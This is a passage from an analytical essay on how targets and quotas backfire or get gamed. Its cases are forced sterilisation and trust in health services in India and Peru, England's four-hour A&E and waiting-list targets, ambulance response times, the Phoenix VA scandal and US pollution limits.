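These programmes also affected people who were never sterilised. In India and Peru, the public health services that recruited people for sterilisation also vaccinated children and delivered babies, so people who wanted to avoid sterilisation might also stay away from vaccination and childbirth care.

*When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* tests this for India's Emergency. It compares districts where sterilisations rose by different amounts, before and after the campaign. It also compares children of the same mother, so that lasting differences between families do not distort the result. Where sterilisations rose more, vaccinations fell substantially and fewer women gave birth in hospital. The evidence suggests this happened because people lost trust rather than because the services on offer changed.

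The economist Pramod Kumar Sur compared states' exposure to the campaign with results from a national health survey taken some 40 years later, in 2015–16. Children in the more exposed states were less likely to have had all their vaccinations. Because those states might have had worse health services anyway, Sur used each state's distance from Delhi, where Sanjay Gandhi's influence was strongest, to isolate differences in exposure unrelated to health care.

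This method works only if distance from Delhi affects vaccination in no other way, which is doubtful. Southern states are far from Delhi, and many have better health services and more educated women. There are also few states to compare, and an incomplete vaccination record does not show that a parent refused. The comparison between children of the same mother is therefore stronger evidence that the campaign reduced vaccination at the time. Sur's result makes a lasting effect plausible but does not establish its size.

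Peru provides better evidence of a long-term effect, because most people learned about the abuses only after Fujimori's government fell in 2000. Leon-Ciliotta and colleagues used a government register of 6,794 people who reported forced sterilisations to compare municipalities with many and few cases, before and after the news spread. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Afterwards, in a municipality with 10% more reported cases, use of contraceptives was 0.7% lower, use of care during pregnancy and birth was 4.1% lower, and children's health was 4.5% worse. The effects lasted until at least 2017, when the data ended.

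These percentages should be applied only to small differences. If each further 10% of cases reduced maternity care by another 4.1%, a municipality with ten times as many cases would use about 64% less of it, which is hard to believe. Registration was also voluntary, so the register undercounts victims, perhaps more in some places than in others. The researchers checked it against a national survey and found a similar pattern across places and years.

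Fear of sterilisation does not fully explain the result. The effect was just as strong among women who had been too young for the programme, and it was not concentrated among the rural, Quechua-speaking or less educated women whom officials had mainly targeted. The effect appeared only in municipalities that had strongly supported Fujimori. Trust fell in the government, the public administration and the courts, but not in other institutions. The researchers conclude that Fujimori's supporters felt let down by a state they had believed in. Some families switched to private clinics, but total use of health services still fell.

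Some of the programme's later effects were good. Leon-Ciliotta and colleagues cite research finding that the children of sterilised women had better health and more schooling. Another study found lower infant mortality where the campaign started earlier, though only among children of non-indigenous mothers. Smaller families may well have helped the children already in them. These gains do not show that force was necessary, since women who wanted fewer children could have chosen contraception freely.

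In one sense, Peruvians lost trust because the truth about the operations became public, rather than because of the operations themselves. Secrecy would have delayed this harm but also allowed the abuses to continue. A government that judges such a programme while it is running will miss this harm, because it appears years later and in services the quota never covered.

### Peru's court cases up to 2026

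In 2002 Peruvian prosecutors began investigating those responsible for the programme, then closed and reopened the case several times. In November 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Peru was responsible for Celia Ramos's forced sterilisation and death. According to the court's official summary of *Caso Ramos Durand y otros vs. Perú* (2026), officials received incentives for recruiting women and used threats and coercion, and the highest levels of the state directed the policy. The court ordered Peru to continue investigating Ramos's death and, where appropriate, to bring those responsible to trial and punish them.

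On 22 October 2026 prosecutors closed the wider case, which named 4,172 victims and 52 suspects. They accepted that staff had systematically sterilised women without consent in 22 of the country's 24 departments, and that this was a crime against humanity (Jara, 2026, *Nueva batalla jurídica para romper impunidad de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú*). They closed the case because of a 2024 law that allows time limits to apply even to crimes against humanity if they were committed before July 2002 (Amnesty International USA, 2026, *Peru*). *Esterilizaciones forzadas* (Bianchi, 2026) reports that Fuerza Popular, the party led by Fujimori's daughter Keiko, had promoted the law.

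The 2025 judgment had expressly forbidden Peru to apply time limits or amnesties in the Ramos case. The victims' lawyers have asked the Inter-American Court to review the closure as part of its monitoring of that judgment. The court can demand an explanation from Peru, call a hearing or issue a new order. In late November 2026, eju.tv's *25N* (2026) reported that victims were still calling for prosecutors to reopen the investigation.

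## Did the four-hour emergency target help or hurt patients?

The dispute over England's four-hour target is about whether enforcing it did patients more harm than good. Hardly anyone objects to its aim of shorter waits for emergency treatment, whereas many of the people living under birth limits and sterilisation quotas rejected the aim of those policies.

The government announced the target in 2000, and it took full effect in December 2004. Hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of A&E patients within four hours of arrival, so a "wait" includes examination and treatment. In November 2010 the government lowered the requirement to 95%. Both thresholds left room for patients who needed to stay longer for medical reasons.

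Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, report that managers who kept missing the target were likely to be fired. In 2011–12, a hospital that fell below 95% in any week also paid a fine of $300 for each patient who had stayed longer than four hours. Hospitals earned an average of $140 per patient treated. A hospital that saw 2,000 patients in a week would pay nothing if 100 of them stayed too long, but $30,300 if 101 did, because the fine would then apply to all 101.

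Hospitals installed software that timed each patient and alerted doctors, for example by changing the colour of the screen after three hours. Most departments also employed someone to watch the clock and warn doctors when a decision was due.

### The spike before four hours

In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in A&E, according to official figures that Bevan and Hood cite. By the spring of 2004, the share had fallen to 5.3%. The 2002 figure is less certain, because nobody systematically collected waiting times before the target.

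Gruber and colleagues examined how hospitals met the target, using detailed records of 24.7 million visits to 184 major emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving jumps just before the four-hour mark and then drops sharply. Data from a large American hospital show no such spike.

Staff could have produced the spike by writing down false times. People who invent times tend to favour certain final digits, so the researchers checked whether each digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often, and concluded that less than 1% of the records were likely to be wrong. They also point out that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, when falsifying a small share of their records would have let them meet it. Both findings are good reasons to think that most of the patients really left before four hours. But the digit test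 can't detect a clock that started late because a patient was kept in an ambulance outside.

### How bunching can show what the target changed

The target applied to all of England at once, so Gruber and colleagues could not do the usual comparison between hospitals with and without it. Instead, they used the spike in patients leaving emergency departments just before the four-hour limit.

The researchers first counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval. They assumed that the target made no difference to patients who left within three hours or after 400 minutes, fitted a smooth curve to those patients, and extended it across the times in between. The curve estimates how many patients would have left in each interval without the target. The researchers chose three hours by eye, because the pattern changes sharply there. They chose 400 minutes so that the number of extra patients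 before four hours, compared with the curve, equalled the number missing afterwards. The extra patients are those who left before the limit because of the target.

Deaths are harder to compare, because patients who stay longer are generally sicker. When a hospital gets some of these patients out within four hours, the death rate among all patients who leave within four hours rises, even if the target harms nobody. An invented example shows how the researchers allow for this.

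| Patients leaving between three and four hours | Number | Deaths within 30 days | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have left then anyway | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Would have left later without the target | 500 | 25 expected | 5.0% |
| Both groups, if the target changed only when they left | 1,500 | 45 expected | 3.0% |
| Both groups, actual result | 1,500 | 39 | 2.6% |

The right comparison for the 2.6% death rate is 3.0%, the rate expected for this mix of patients, and it shows six fewer deaths. Comparing 2.6% with 2.0% would wrongly suggest that the target had killed people. The researchers also compared actual with expected figures for admissions, tests and costs.

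The method estimates what would happen if hospitals kept their staff and computer systems but no longer had a reason to meet the four-hour target. Introducing the target also brought more staff and new computer systems, so the method does not measure the full effect of introducing it.

### Fewer deaths and more admissions

The target cut time in the department by an average of 21 minutes, or 8%, for patients in the affected range. Those who would otherwise have passed the four-hour mark left 59 minutes earlier. Doctors ordered about 5% more tests, such as X-rays and blood tests, but did not give more treatments in A&E.

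Doctors also admitted about 4.6 more patients per hundred, most of whom they would otherwise have sent home. Since the researchers found no significant increase in procedures or in time spent on the wards, doctors probably made many of these admissions just to meet the four-hour target. The government still paid hospitals for them, and total costs rose by about 5%.

Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14% of the expected rate. Gruber and colleagues calculate that 17,800 more patients survived for at least 30 days in 2012–13 because of the target. That is nearly 4% of England's annual deaths, a large effect for waits that were 21 minutes shorter. After a year the reduction was only 3% of the expected rate, mainly because many more patients die within a year than within a month. If the benefit lasted only a year, each year of life gained cost $43,000, just above the $28,000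 to $42,000 that British health authorities normally accepted.

The deaths come from national records outside the hospitals' control, so they are much better evidence of a real benefit than the waiting times.

### Two assumptions behind the estimate

The method assumes that the target did not affect patients who would have left within three hours. If doctors neglected these patients to hurry others out, the estimate would leave out some of the harm. Gruber and colleagues looked at how long new arrivals waited when many patients were close to the four-hour limit. New patients likely to need three to four hours waited unusually long, but those likely to leave within three hours did not. Doctors were therefore delaying some patients to keep others within the limit. These delays fell within the range of waiting times that the study measures, so the estimate of deaths should include their effects.

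But the test covers only patients in the same emergency department. An unnecessary admission takes a bed that another patient may need, and a doctor called down to A&E is away from the wards. The study would not measure any harm this caused to patients elsewhere in the hospital.

The other assumption is that the patients doctors moved forward were typical of all those who would have stayed longer than four hours. In the example, their expected death rate was 5%. If doctors had moved only healthier patients, whose expected death rate was 3.8%, the expected number of deaths would have been 39, and the target would have saved nobody.

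Gruber and colleagues checked this using characteristics that a hospital can't change. The patients they identified as moved were about as old as expected and as likely to have arrived by ambulance. These patients had slightly more previous illness, which would make the target look less beneficial than it was. But age, sex, ambulance use and previous illness together explain only about 6% of the variation in who died. Doctors at the bedside knew much more about a patient's risk, and they had a good reason to keep an unstable patient past the limit.

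Deaths from circulatory, respiratory and digestive conditions accounted for about 70% of the reduction, while cancer deaths did not fall significantly. This pattern is consistent with shorter waits saving lives, since an hour's delay matters in a stroke but seldom in cancer. If the result came only from doctors holding back their sickest patients, we would expect cancer deaths to appear to fall too. This selection could still make the benefit look larger than it was, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

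### Why the researchers credit shorter waits

The target shortened waits and increased admissions, and either change could have saved lives. To separate the two effects, Gruber and colleagues looked for groups of patients in which only one was large.

They first compared 36 groups of diagnoses. Patients with more dangerous conditions had larger cuts in waiting time but no larger increase in admissions, and their death rates fell most. This suggests that shorter waits reduced deaths, but any treatment that prevented a fixed share of deaths would save more lives among people who were more likely to die.

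The comparison between crowded and uncrowded wards is more convincing. When wards were full, A&E doctors could not admit as many extra patients, but the target shortened waits by about as much as usual. The benefit did not shrink on those days, though it should have if the extra admissions were saving lives.

About half of the time saved was before treatment began, and most of the rest came from shorter treatment in A&E. Patients with serious conditions could therefore reach a specialist sooner. In an article for VoxEU, the researchers acknowledge that this part of their evidence does not prove what caused the reduction in deaths.

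Their study suggests that A&E staff behaved more like the neglectful agent in the two-task example than the balanced one. Without the target, they let patients stay longer than was good for them, perhaps because it is hard to tell on arrival which patients can't safely wait.

### Other studies that looked for harm

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for the target's side effects in data from all 155 English hospital trusts, which each run one or more hospitals. They checked for reallocation, which they call effort substitution, and for gaming, by which they mean making results look better than they are. Waits fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the harmful effects critics had predicted.

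This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that doctors admitted extra patients. The affected range contains only about a third of A&E patients, so the extra admissions come to perhaps one or two per hundred visits, which is easy to miss in figures for a whole trust. Kelman and Friedman's result is good evidence against widespread, severe displacement, but it can't rule out serious harm at a few hospitals.

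Suzanne Mason and colleagues examined 15 English emergency departments over the same period. More patients left within four hours, but a growing share left in the last 20 minutes before the limit, especially older people and those who needed admission. The King's Fund, a health think tank, cites a similar official analysis from 2009, in which 66% of the patients who left in the last ten minutes went to a ward, compared with 21% of all emergency department patients.

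These figures show that the four-hour target influenced decisions about the patients who most needed care, but not whether it harmed those patients. Staff might have moved a frail patient to an unsuitable ward before doctors had finished testing, or found a suitable bed that nobody would otherwise have looked for until the evening.

### Mid Staffordshire and the Francis inquiry

The most serious allegations concern Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, where patients suffered severe neglect between 2005 and 2009. Some had no help with eating and drinking, and others lay in soiled bedding.

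In 2009 the health service's inspectorate reported that A&E had too few doctors and nurses. Receptionists with no medical training were deciding how urgently new arrivals needed help. Managers took doctors away from seriously ill patients to treat minor cases that were about to pass the four-hour limit. A nurse, Helene Donnelly, later testified that senior colleagues had pressured staff to falsify waiting times.

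Moving doctors to minor cases is a clear example of displacement. Gruber and colleagues found no general sign of this kind of displacement in 2011–13, when hospitals had been under the target for much longer and Stafford had made everyone more alert to the danger. Both findings can be true, because the worst of 184 departments can differ greatly from the average.

Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries into the trust, one that reported in 2010 and a public inquiry that reported in 2013. He blamed the trust's board above all, for failing to listen to patients and staff and for tolerating poor standards. In the second report, he concluded that the board failed partly because it put three aims ahead of acceptable care: meeting national waiting targets, balancing the budget and winning foundation status, which would give the trust more independence.

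Francis did not conclude that the four-hour target alone had caused the neglect, or recommend abolishing waiting targets. Much of the worst care took place on ordinary wards, where the target no longer applied and the nursing shortage was a more direct cause. Francis also warned that the statistics could not show how many patients had died because of poor care, although newspapers often used them to report a total of 400 to 1,200.

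Stafford was cutting costs while it tried to meet the target. Unless a hospital has spare staff, it has to take nurses from other patients to speed up A&E.

### Australia's four-hour target

Western Australia introduced its own four-hour rule in 2009. A national target followed in 2012, with reward payments for the states. The aim was for 90% of patients to leave the emergency department within four hours by 2015.

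Gary Geelhoed and Nicholas de Klerk studied six hospitals in Perth. At the three largest, severe overcrowding in A&E fell sharply after the rule came in, and the death rate fell by 13% between 2009–10 and 2010–11, from 1.12% to 0.98%. The death rate did not change at the three smaller hospitals. The timing is consistent with the rule helping patients, but a drop over one year in a few hospitals could have other causes.

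Clair Sullivan and colleagues later compared 59 Australian hospitals. Death rates among emergency admissions, adjusted for the kinds of patients admitted, were lower at hospitals where more patients left the emergency department within four hours. The researchers found no further improvement above about 83% of patients.

That result suggests that most of the benefit comes from ending the long delays, and that forcing a hospital from 85% to 95% might disrupt care for little benefit. It isn't proof, because few hospitals were above 83%, and those that moved patients quickly may have been better run in other ways. Gruber and colleagues found a large benefit in England when most hospitals were close to 95%, so the two studies support different conclusions about how strict a target should be.

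### Long waits and deaths as performance fell

The share of patients leaving A&E within four hours fell from 95.7% in 2013–14, the last year England met the target, to 70.8% in 2022–23. The National Audit Office reports that yearly visits rose from 21.5 million in 2011–12 to 28 million in 2025–26, while average bed occupancy rose from 87% to 92%. A hospital with no free beds cannot end a patient's measured wait by admitting them. Adding A&E staff does not solve this, and waits have improved only slightly even though the number of hospital doctors grew by 34% between 2021 and 2025.

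The health service introduced its easier interim targets only in 2023, after performance had reached its lowest point. So although hospitals missed the target more often as officials lowered their demands, this does not show that the lower demands caused the decline.

In 2022 Simon Jones and colleagues published a study of more than five million people admitted through English emergency departments between 2016 and 2018. Death rates began to rise when patients spent more than about five hours in A&E. There was one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose move to a ward was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival. The researchers adjusted for factors including age, other illnesses and crowding in the department, but patients who are hard to diagnose may wait longer and also be more likely to die.

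Black (2022) argued in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* that the study showed the four-hour target was clinically important. The health service was planning to abolish the target at the time. The argument is strong for preventing long waits but weaker for a limit of exactly four hours, because the patients at greatest risk had waited much longer.

The study also raises a doubt about the size of the benefit that Gruber and colleagues found. They estimate one fewer death per 250 affected patients from an average of 21 minutes saved. Jones and colleagues find one extra death per 82 patients after a delay of hours, among people ill enough to be admitted. The first effect is considerably larger per minute. The early hours may matter more than later ones, or Gruber and colleagues' 14% estimate may be too high.

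### Emergency waits in late 2026

According to the Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* (2026), hospitals have an objective of 82% in the current planning framework, in addition to the 95% standard and the goal of 85% for 2028–29. The national figure of 74.9% for 2025–26 includes minor injury centres, which almost always meet the standard. At the major departments, which treat the most urgent cases, the figure was 60.9%. None of the 120 trusts with a major department reached 95% in July 2026, according to NHS England (2026).

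The interim targets for 2024, 2025 and 2026 applied only to March. Performance is usually worse in winter, so a single spring month is a poor guide to the year. In March 2026 hospitals reached 77.1%, just short of the required 78%.

Under the four-hour target, a patient who leaves after five hours and one who leaves after 20 count the same. In 2025 the health service therefore added a second target, that no more than 10% of patients should spend 12 hours or more in A&E. Hospitals met it in 2025–26, but the share of patients staying that long was still about three times as high as before the pandemic. An analysis by the Office for National Statistics suggests that patients who stay 12 hours or more are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who wait two hours.

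Official statistics also measure 12-hour waits in two ways, either from the patient's arrival or from a doctor's decision to admit them. National Health Executive reports that 54,314 people waited more than 12 hours after the decision to admit in October 2025. Counting from arrival, the figure was roughly 165,000, or one in nine patients at major departments. It rose to more than 170,000 in October 2026, according to *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon* (2026), a statement from the Royal College of Emergency Medicine.

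## Were shorter waiting lists and faster ambulance times real?

Researchers can make a more direct comparison for planned operations and ambulance calls than for the four-hour limit. The government in London set health policy for the whole United Kingdom until 1999, when Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland took charge of their own services. None of them adopted England's combination of strict waiting limits, public rankings and sacked managers.

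In England, nobody was supposed to be waiting more than 18 months for a planned admission by March 2001. The government then shortened the limit in steps, to six months by December 2005, and reported waits fell too. According to Bevan and Hood, almost nobody on the English list in March 2003 had waited more than 12 months, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Waits for a first appointment with a specialist fell even more. The number of people waiting over 26 weeks for one fell from 144,200 in March 1999 to 17 in March 2003, according to a minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard, 2003).

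Hospitals supplied these figures themselves. In 2002 auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Hansard's *health care targets* quotes the auditors describing another trick, used by some trusts, that complied with official guidelines. These trusts offered patients an appointment at very short notice, recorded a "patient cancellation" when the patients could not come, and restarted their wait from zero.

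### England compared with Scotland

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) used better data, from hospital records that give the date a doctor decided to admit each patient and the date the patient came in. The researchers compared how waits changed in England and in Scotland between the two years before April 1999 and the four years after April 2000. If waits in both countries would have followed the same trend without the English targets, any difference between the two changes is due to those targets.

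By this estimate, the targets cut the average wait, which had been roughly three months, by 13 days. The changes followed the pattern expected from a limit on maximum waits. The wait that one patient in ten exceeds fell by 55 days, while the median hardly changed and the shortest waits grew by about a day.

The 13 days are the difference between two changes. The published coefficients imply that the average English wait fell by only about 4 days, while the average Scottish wait rose by about 8. England had started with longer waits, and its average over those four years was still about two weeks longer than Scotland's. The estimate assumes that English waits would have grown longer without the targets, as Scottish ones did. That is plausible, since waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed similar trends to Scotland's. But Scotland was also reorganising its health service in those years,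 which may have slowed its hospitals.

The comparison with Wales helps here. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming & Shaming*, also found that the English regime reduced waits.

Propper and colleagues then checked whether hospitals had met the target in ways that harmed other patients. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, so hospitals did not appear to be treating fewer patients. The targets had no measurable effect on length of stay or emergency admissions, so there was no sign that hospitals were discharging patients early or neglecting emergencies. Urgent patients did not wait longer to make room for people close to the limit. Death rates did not rise, and some fell.

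Investigators found some manipulation of the waiting lists. Hospitals could suspend a patient who was unfit for surgery or unable to come, and the time suspended did not count towards the target. They could also remove a patient from the list altogether. Both happened more often than they should have. Suspensions can't explain the shorter waits in this study, because it measures the time from the decision to admit until admission, including any time suspended. Removals are a bigger problem, because a patient who was removed and never admitted would not appear in the data.

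This is good evidence that the longest waits really became shorter. The evidence that shortening them harmed no one is weaker. The researchers judged the quality of care mainly by deaths and studied people admitted to hospital, so they could not detect harm to outpatients who survived.

### Bristol Eye Hospital

Bristol Eye Hospital caused this kind of harm when it met its waiting-time limit for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits. Many follow-up patients have a long-term disease such as glaucoma, which can destroy their sight without monitoring and treatment. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *Mike Burdon, President RCOphth strongly condemns failure to stop the continuing crisis* (2018) reports that the hospital was cancelling more than 1,000 appointments a month and that some patients waited 20 months longer than planned.

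The figure of 25 patients harmed in two years comes from the hospital's clinical incident forms and was reported by a parliamentary committee in July 2003. Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003) says the committee found that 25 people "went blind or lost some of their sight", so the figure covers partial loss of sight as well as blindness. In Hansard (2004), the committee's chair, Tony Wright, complained that press reports had turned tens of patients into hundreds and then thousands, based on one paragraph about an eye surgeon's evidence. Later accounts agree on 25, but they all seem to rely on that evidence, so they do not confirm it independently. Incident forms also miss unreported cases.

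Mike Burdon, then the college's president, thought in 2018 that the argument about targets may have distracted people from the deeper problem that eye clinics had too little capacity for a growing number of patients. A study the college published in 2017 found that up to 22 people a month were permanently losing sight because of delayed or cancelled appointments. That figure covers the whole country, whereas Bristol's 25 were at one hospital.

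The two explanations are compatible. A clinic with too few doctors has to make some patients wait, and in Bristol the target influenced which ones. Without it, more new patients would have waited instead of follow-up patients, some of them with an undiagnosed disease that was threatening their sight. Nobody counted how many patients the target helped, so its net effect is unknown. But doctors already knew which follow-up patients were at risk, and the target gave the hospital a reason to put them behind new patients whose needs it did not yet know.

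### The eight-minute ambulance target

From the late 1990s, English ambulance services sorted emergency calls into three categories. The target of reaching 75% within eight minutes applied to category A, the calls that might be immediately life-threatening. The main reason for the target was cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping. In a Scottish study of cardiac arrest patients reached by ambulance within 14 minutes, 6% survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that 8% would have survived if crews had arrived within eight minutes, and 10% if they had arrived within five.

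All four countries eventually adopted the target, but only England published a ranking that could shame a service for missing it. In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin (2009) report that England reached 75% on average from 2003, while Wales and Scotland stayed below 60% and Northern Ireland managed 51% in 2005–06. The Welsh government lowered its target to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, but the service missed those too. Auditors blamed poor management, including inflexible shifts and old vehicles that kept breaking down. Lack of money does not explain the failure, because Wales spent more per head on ambulances than rural services in England did.

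England's star ratings began to cover ambulance services in 2002. The ratings gave some standards much more weight than others, which allows a second comparison.

| Standard | Weight in the star ratings | Services meeting it, 2000–01 (of 32) | Services meeting it, 2004–05 (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 25 |
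| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target, dropped in 2004 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

The ambulance services improved where a failure could lower their rating. They did no better on less urgent calls, and on one standard they did worse. Some of this was intended, since the categories were meant to send ambulances to the most urgent cases first. But urgent requests from family doctors did not count as category A, so a service could give them lower priority even when the patient was seriously ill.

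### What a spike at eight minutes can reveal

Inspectors measured the spikes at eight minutes in some ambulance services' records. They fitted a line to the category A calls answered between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, extended it to predict how many calls should fall between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the recorded number.

Suppose a service has 2,000 category A calls and reports that it reached 75% of them within the eight-minute deadline. The line predicts 300 calls in the minute after the deadline, but the record contains only 200. If staff changed the times of the missing 100 calls to make them appear on time, the true result is 70%.

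The four-hour target also produced a spike just before the deadline, and most of it was real, because doctors can choose to discharge a patient then. Ambulance crews have much less control over exactly when they arrive. Faster driving would shorten many journeys without leaving a sudden gap just after eight minutes. Inspectors still have to look at the whole chart, because rounding can also produce a spike at eight minutes. One service had a spike at every minute because staff recorded times to the nearest minute.

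About a third of ambulance services had altered their recorded response times. The inspectors estimated that the largest alterations improved a service's result by at most 6%, while performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that most of the improvement was real.

This conclusion covers only falsification that leaves a gap in the chart. If a service starts its clock 30 seconds late on every call, all its recorded times fall by 30 seconds and the chart stays smooth. A 2006 audit found that six of 31 services had failed to record response times accurately, and that some had not started the clock when the call came in. Staff also continued to alter times manually. At the Wiltshire service, which inspectors had already identified as one of the worst offenders, control-room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

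Services could also improve their results by changing which calls they counted. If ambulances reached 60 of 100 life-threatening calls within eight minutes, the result would be 60%. If the control room then moved 20 of the 40 late calls into a lower category, the result would rise to 75% (60 of 80), although no patient had been reached sooner. Staff at many services alleged that this happened. Inspectors found firm evidence of it only once, but the 2006 audit found that some services had changed a call's category after the ambulance arrived.

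The definition of category A was loose enough for services to select which calls counted towards the target. Some services put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in the category and others more than 50%. Patients can't have differed that much from one area to the next, so a result of 75% meant different things in different places. But a lasting difference in definitions would not by itself make results improve over time. Selection could explain the English gains only if services narrowed the category as the pressure grew, and nobody has shown that they did this on a large scale.

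Faster responses also do not show how many lives the target saved. The government had predicted that it would save up to 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 with heart attacks. Bevan and Hamblin wanted services to report how often crews restarted a patient's heart, because a service with genuinely faster responses should do so more often. The star ratings never included this measure.

### The veterans' hospitals in Phoenix

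The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. Its managers had a goal of seeing patients within 14 days, and their bonuses and pay depended partly on reported waiting times. In 2014 a whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for appointments in Phoenix, Arizona.

The VA measured a wait from the patient's "desired date". Suppose a veteran called on 1 March and wanted to see a doctor as soon as possible, but the first free appointment was on 1 June. The correct wait was 92 days. If the clerk offered 1 June and then entered it as the desired date, the recorded wait was zero. Investigators interviewed 79 staff, and 30 said they had used the wrong desired date. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or been told to, by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date.

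The VA Office of Inspector General, which audits the department independently, checked a sample of 226 first appointments in Phoenix. Its *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) reports that these patients waited an average of 115 days, while the official average was 24. About 84% waited more than 14 days, compared with 43% in the official figures. English ambulance services that altered their recorded times exaggerated a real improvement, but the figures reported in Phoenix bore little relation to the actual waits.

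Many other veterans had no recorded wait. About 1,400 people were on the official electronic list in April 2014. The VA Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), identified over 3,500 more who were waiting but not on that list. Some of their names were on printouts that staff kept in their desks for days or weeks.

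These false records were more dangerous than the false birth rates that Chinese mayors reported, because the clinic in Phoenix used its list to decide whom to call next, and a veteran missing from it might never get an appointment. The mayors' figures went to the province and played no part in anyone's medical care.

Investigators found that 40 patients died between April 2013 and April 2014 while on the official waiting list. That number alone is weak evidence about the effect of waiting, because many veterans are old or ill. Among 2,000 people with a yearly death rate of 2%, 40 would die in a year even if they all saw a doctor immediately. Some patients on the list were also already getting care elsewhere, for example from a heart specialist.

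The VA Office of Inspector General examined the records of 3,409 patients. It found 28 with medically significant delays, of whom six had died. Another 17 had received poor care for reasons unrelated to waiting, and 14 of them had died. The office could not conclusively say that a lack of timely care had caused any of these deaths, which leaves open whether it contributed to some of them.

Investigators opened inquiries at 93 VA sites and found that manipulated wait times were common throughout the system, not just in Phoenix. The inspector general had published 18 reports on scheduling and long waits since 2005, so the department had plenty of warning. After the interim report, the department removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts.

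### England's 18-week standard and the checking of lists

The early English limits applied separately to the wait for a specialist and the wait for admission. The National Audit Office (2001) pointed out that, for most patients, the health service did not calculate the total time from seeing a family doctor to being treated. Published figures also left out the time patients spent waiting for tests between the two stages, so a hospital could meet both limits while patients waited months for a scan.

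The 18-week standard, which came into force in 2008, closes this gap by measuring the whole period from referral to the start of treatment. Hospitals are now supposed to ensure that 92% of people on the list have waited less than 18 weeks. They last met this target nationally in 2016, and the government has promised to meet it again by March 2029.

The clock still stops when treatment starts, so the standard does not cover the follow-up visits that Bristol cancelled. In its *College comment on the Public Accounts Committee enquiry on NHS waiting times*, the Royal College of Ophthalmologists says that eye care has more follow-up waits than any other specialty, and asks for those patients to get higher priority. HSSIB, which investigates safety in the English health service, found that few hospital eye services were submitting the data needed to track these delays nationally.

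Measuring a longer period also creates more opportunities for error, because staff have to link records from several departments. The Public Accounts Committee's *Confidence in hospital trusts meeting waiting time target undermined* (2014) describes trusts struggling with computer and paper systems that did not work well together. Lists with errors need checking because some people on them have recovered, moved away or had treatment elsewhere, and some appear twice.

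These checks became controversial in 2025 and 2026. NHS England had paid hospitals to do extra ones, and critics objected that part of the fall in the waiting list came from removing names rather than treating patients. Defenders replied that the list should contain only people who still need care.

Both can be right about the same check. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 people on its waiting list and 600 have waited less than 18 weeks, so its result is 60%. It messages the other 400 and removes 100 of them. Sixty of those removed no longer need treatment, but the other 40 still do and missed the message.

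| | People on the list | Waiting less than 18 weeks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 1,000 | 600 | 60.0% |
| After removing the 60 who no longer need care | 940 | 600 | 63.8% |
| After also removing the 40 who still do | 900 | 600 | 66.7% |

The first removal corrects the record, and the second is selection. Both make the result look better without shortening anyone's wait. The published percentage can't show how much of the rise came from each. To find out, somebody would have to contact a random sample of the people removed, or count how many later got another referral from a doctor.

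A waiting list can also leave out people who should be on it, and a hospital that earns money or a better result by removing names has little reason to look for them. In Phoenix, a check that only looked for names to delete would have shortened the official list and missed the 3,500 veterans who were not on it.

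## Did emissions limits cut pollution or move it?

A factory that evades a pollution limit still has to put the pollution somewhere, whereas a hospital can improve its figures by deleting a name. The factory can send the pollution to another place, turn it into a substance that no limit covers, or release it when nobody is measuring. Researchers can often look for this pollution using satellites, air samples and river stations that the polluter does not run. They have found a good deal of displaced pollution, and also some very large reductions.

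### Tall chimneys and acid rain

Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the US government limited the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the air, which officials measured with monitors near the ground. A coal power station could meet the limit by removing sulphur or by building a taller chimney, which spread the same sulphur over a larger area. The US Government Accountability Office's *Air Quality* (2011) reports two chimneys above 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. The Tennessee Valley Authority had to cut back operations at one plant on 55 days a year because of bad local air. According to the National Academies, the Authority expected two 1,000-foot chimneys to reduce this to zero.

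The air near the plants got cleaner. But winds are faster higher up, so the sulphur travelled further and had more time to turn into acid rain and fine particles. If each extra unit of pollution someone breathes does the same damage, spreading it over many people does as much harm in total as concentrating it on a few.

It is less clear who was responsible. *Did state regulation of power plants cause an increase in pollution exportation?* (Bellas and Lange, 2008) found that plants regulated by their own states did not get taller chimneys than those regulated by the federal government. Many people had believed that they did, since a state gains by exporting its pollution.

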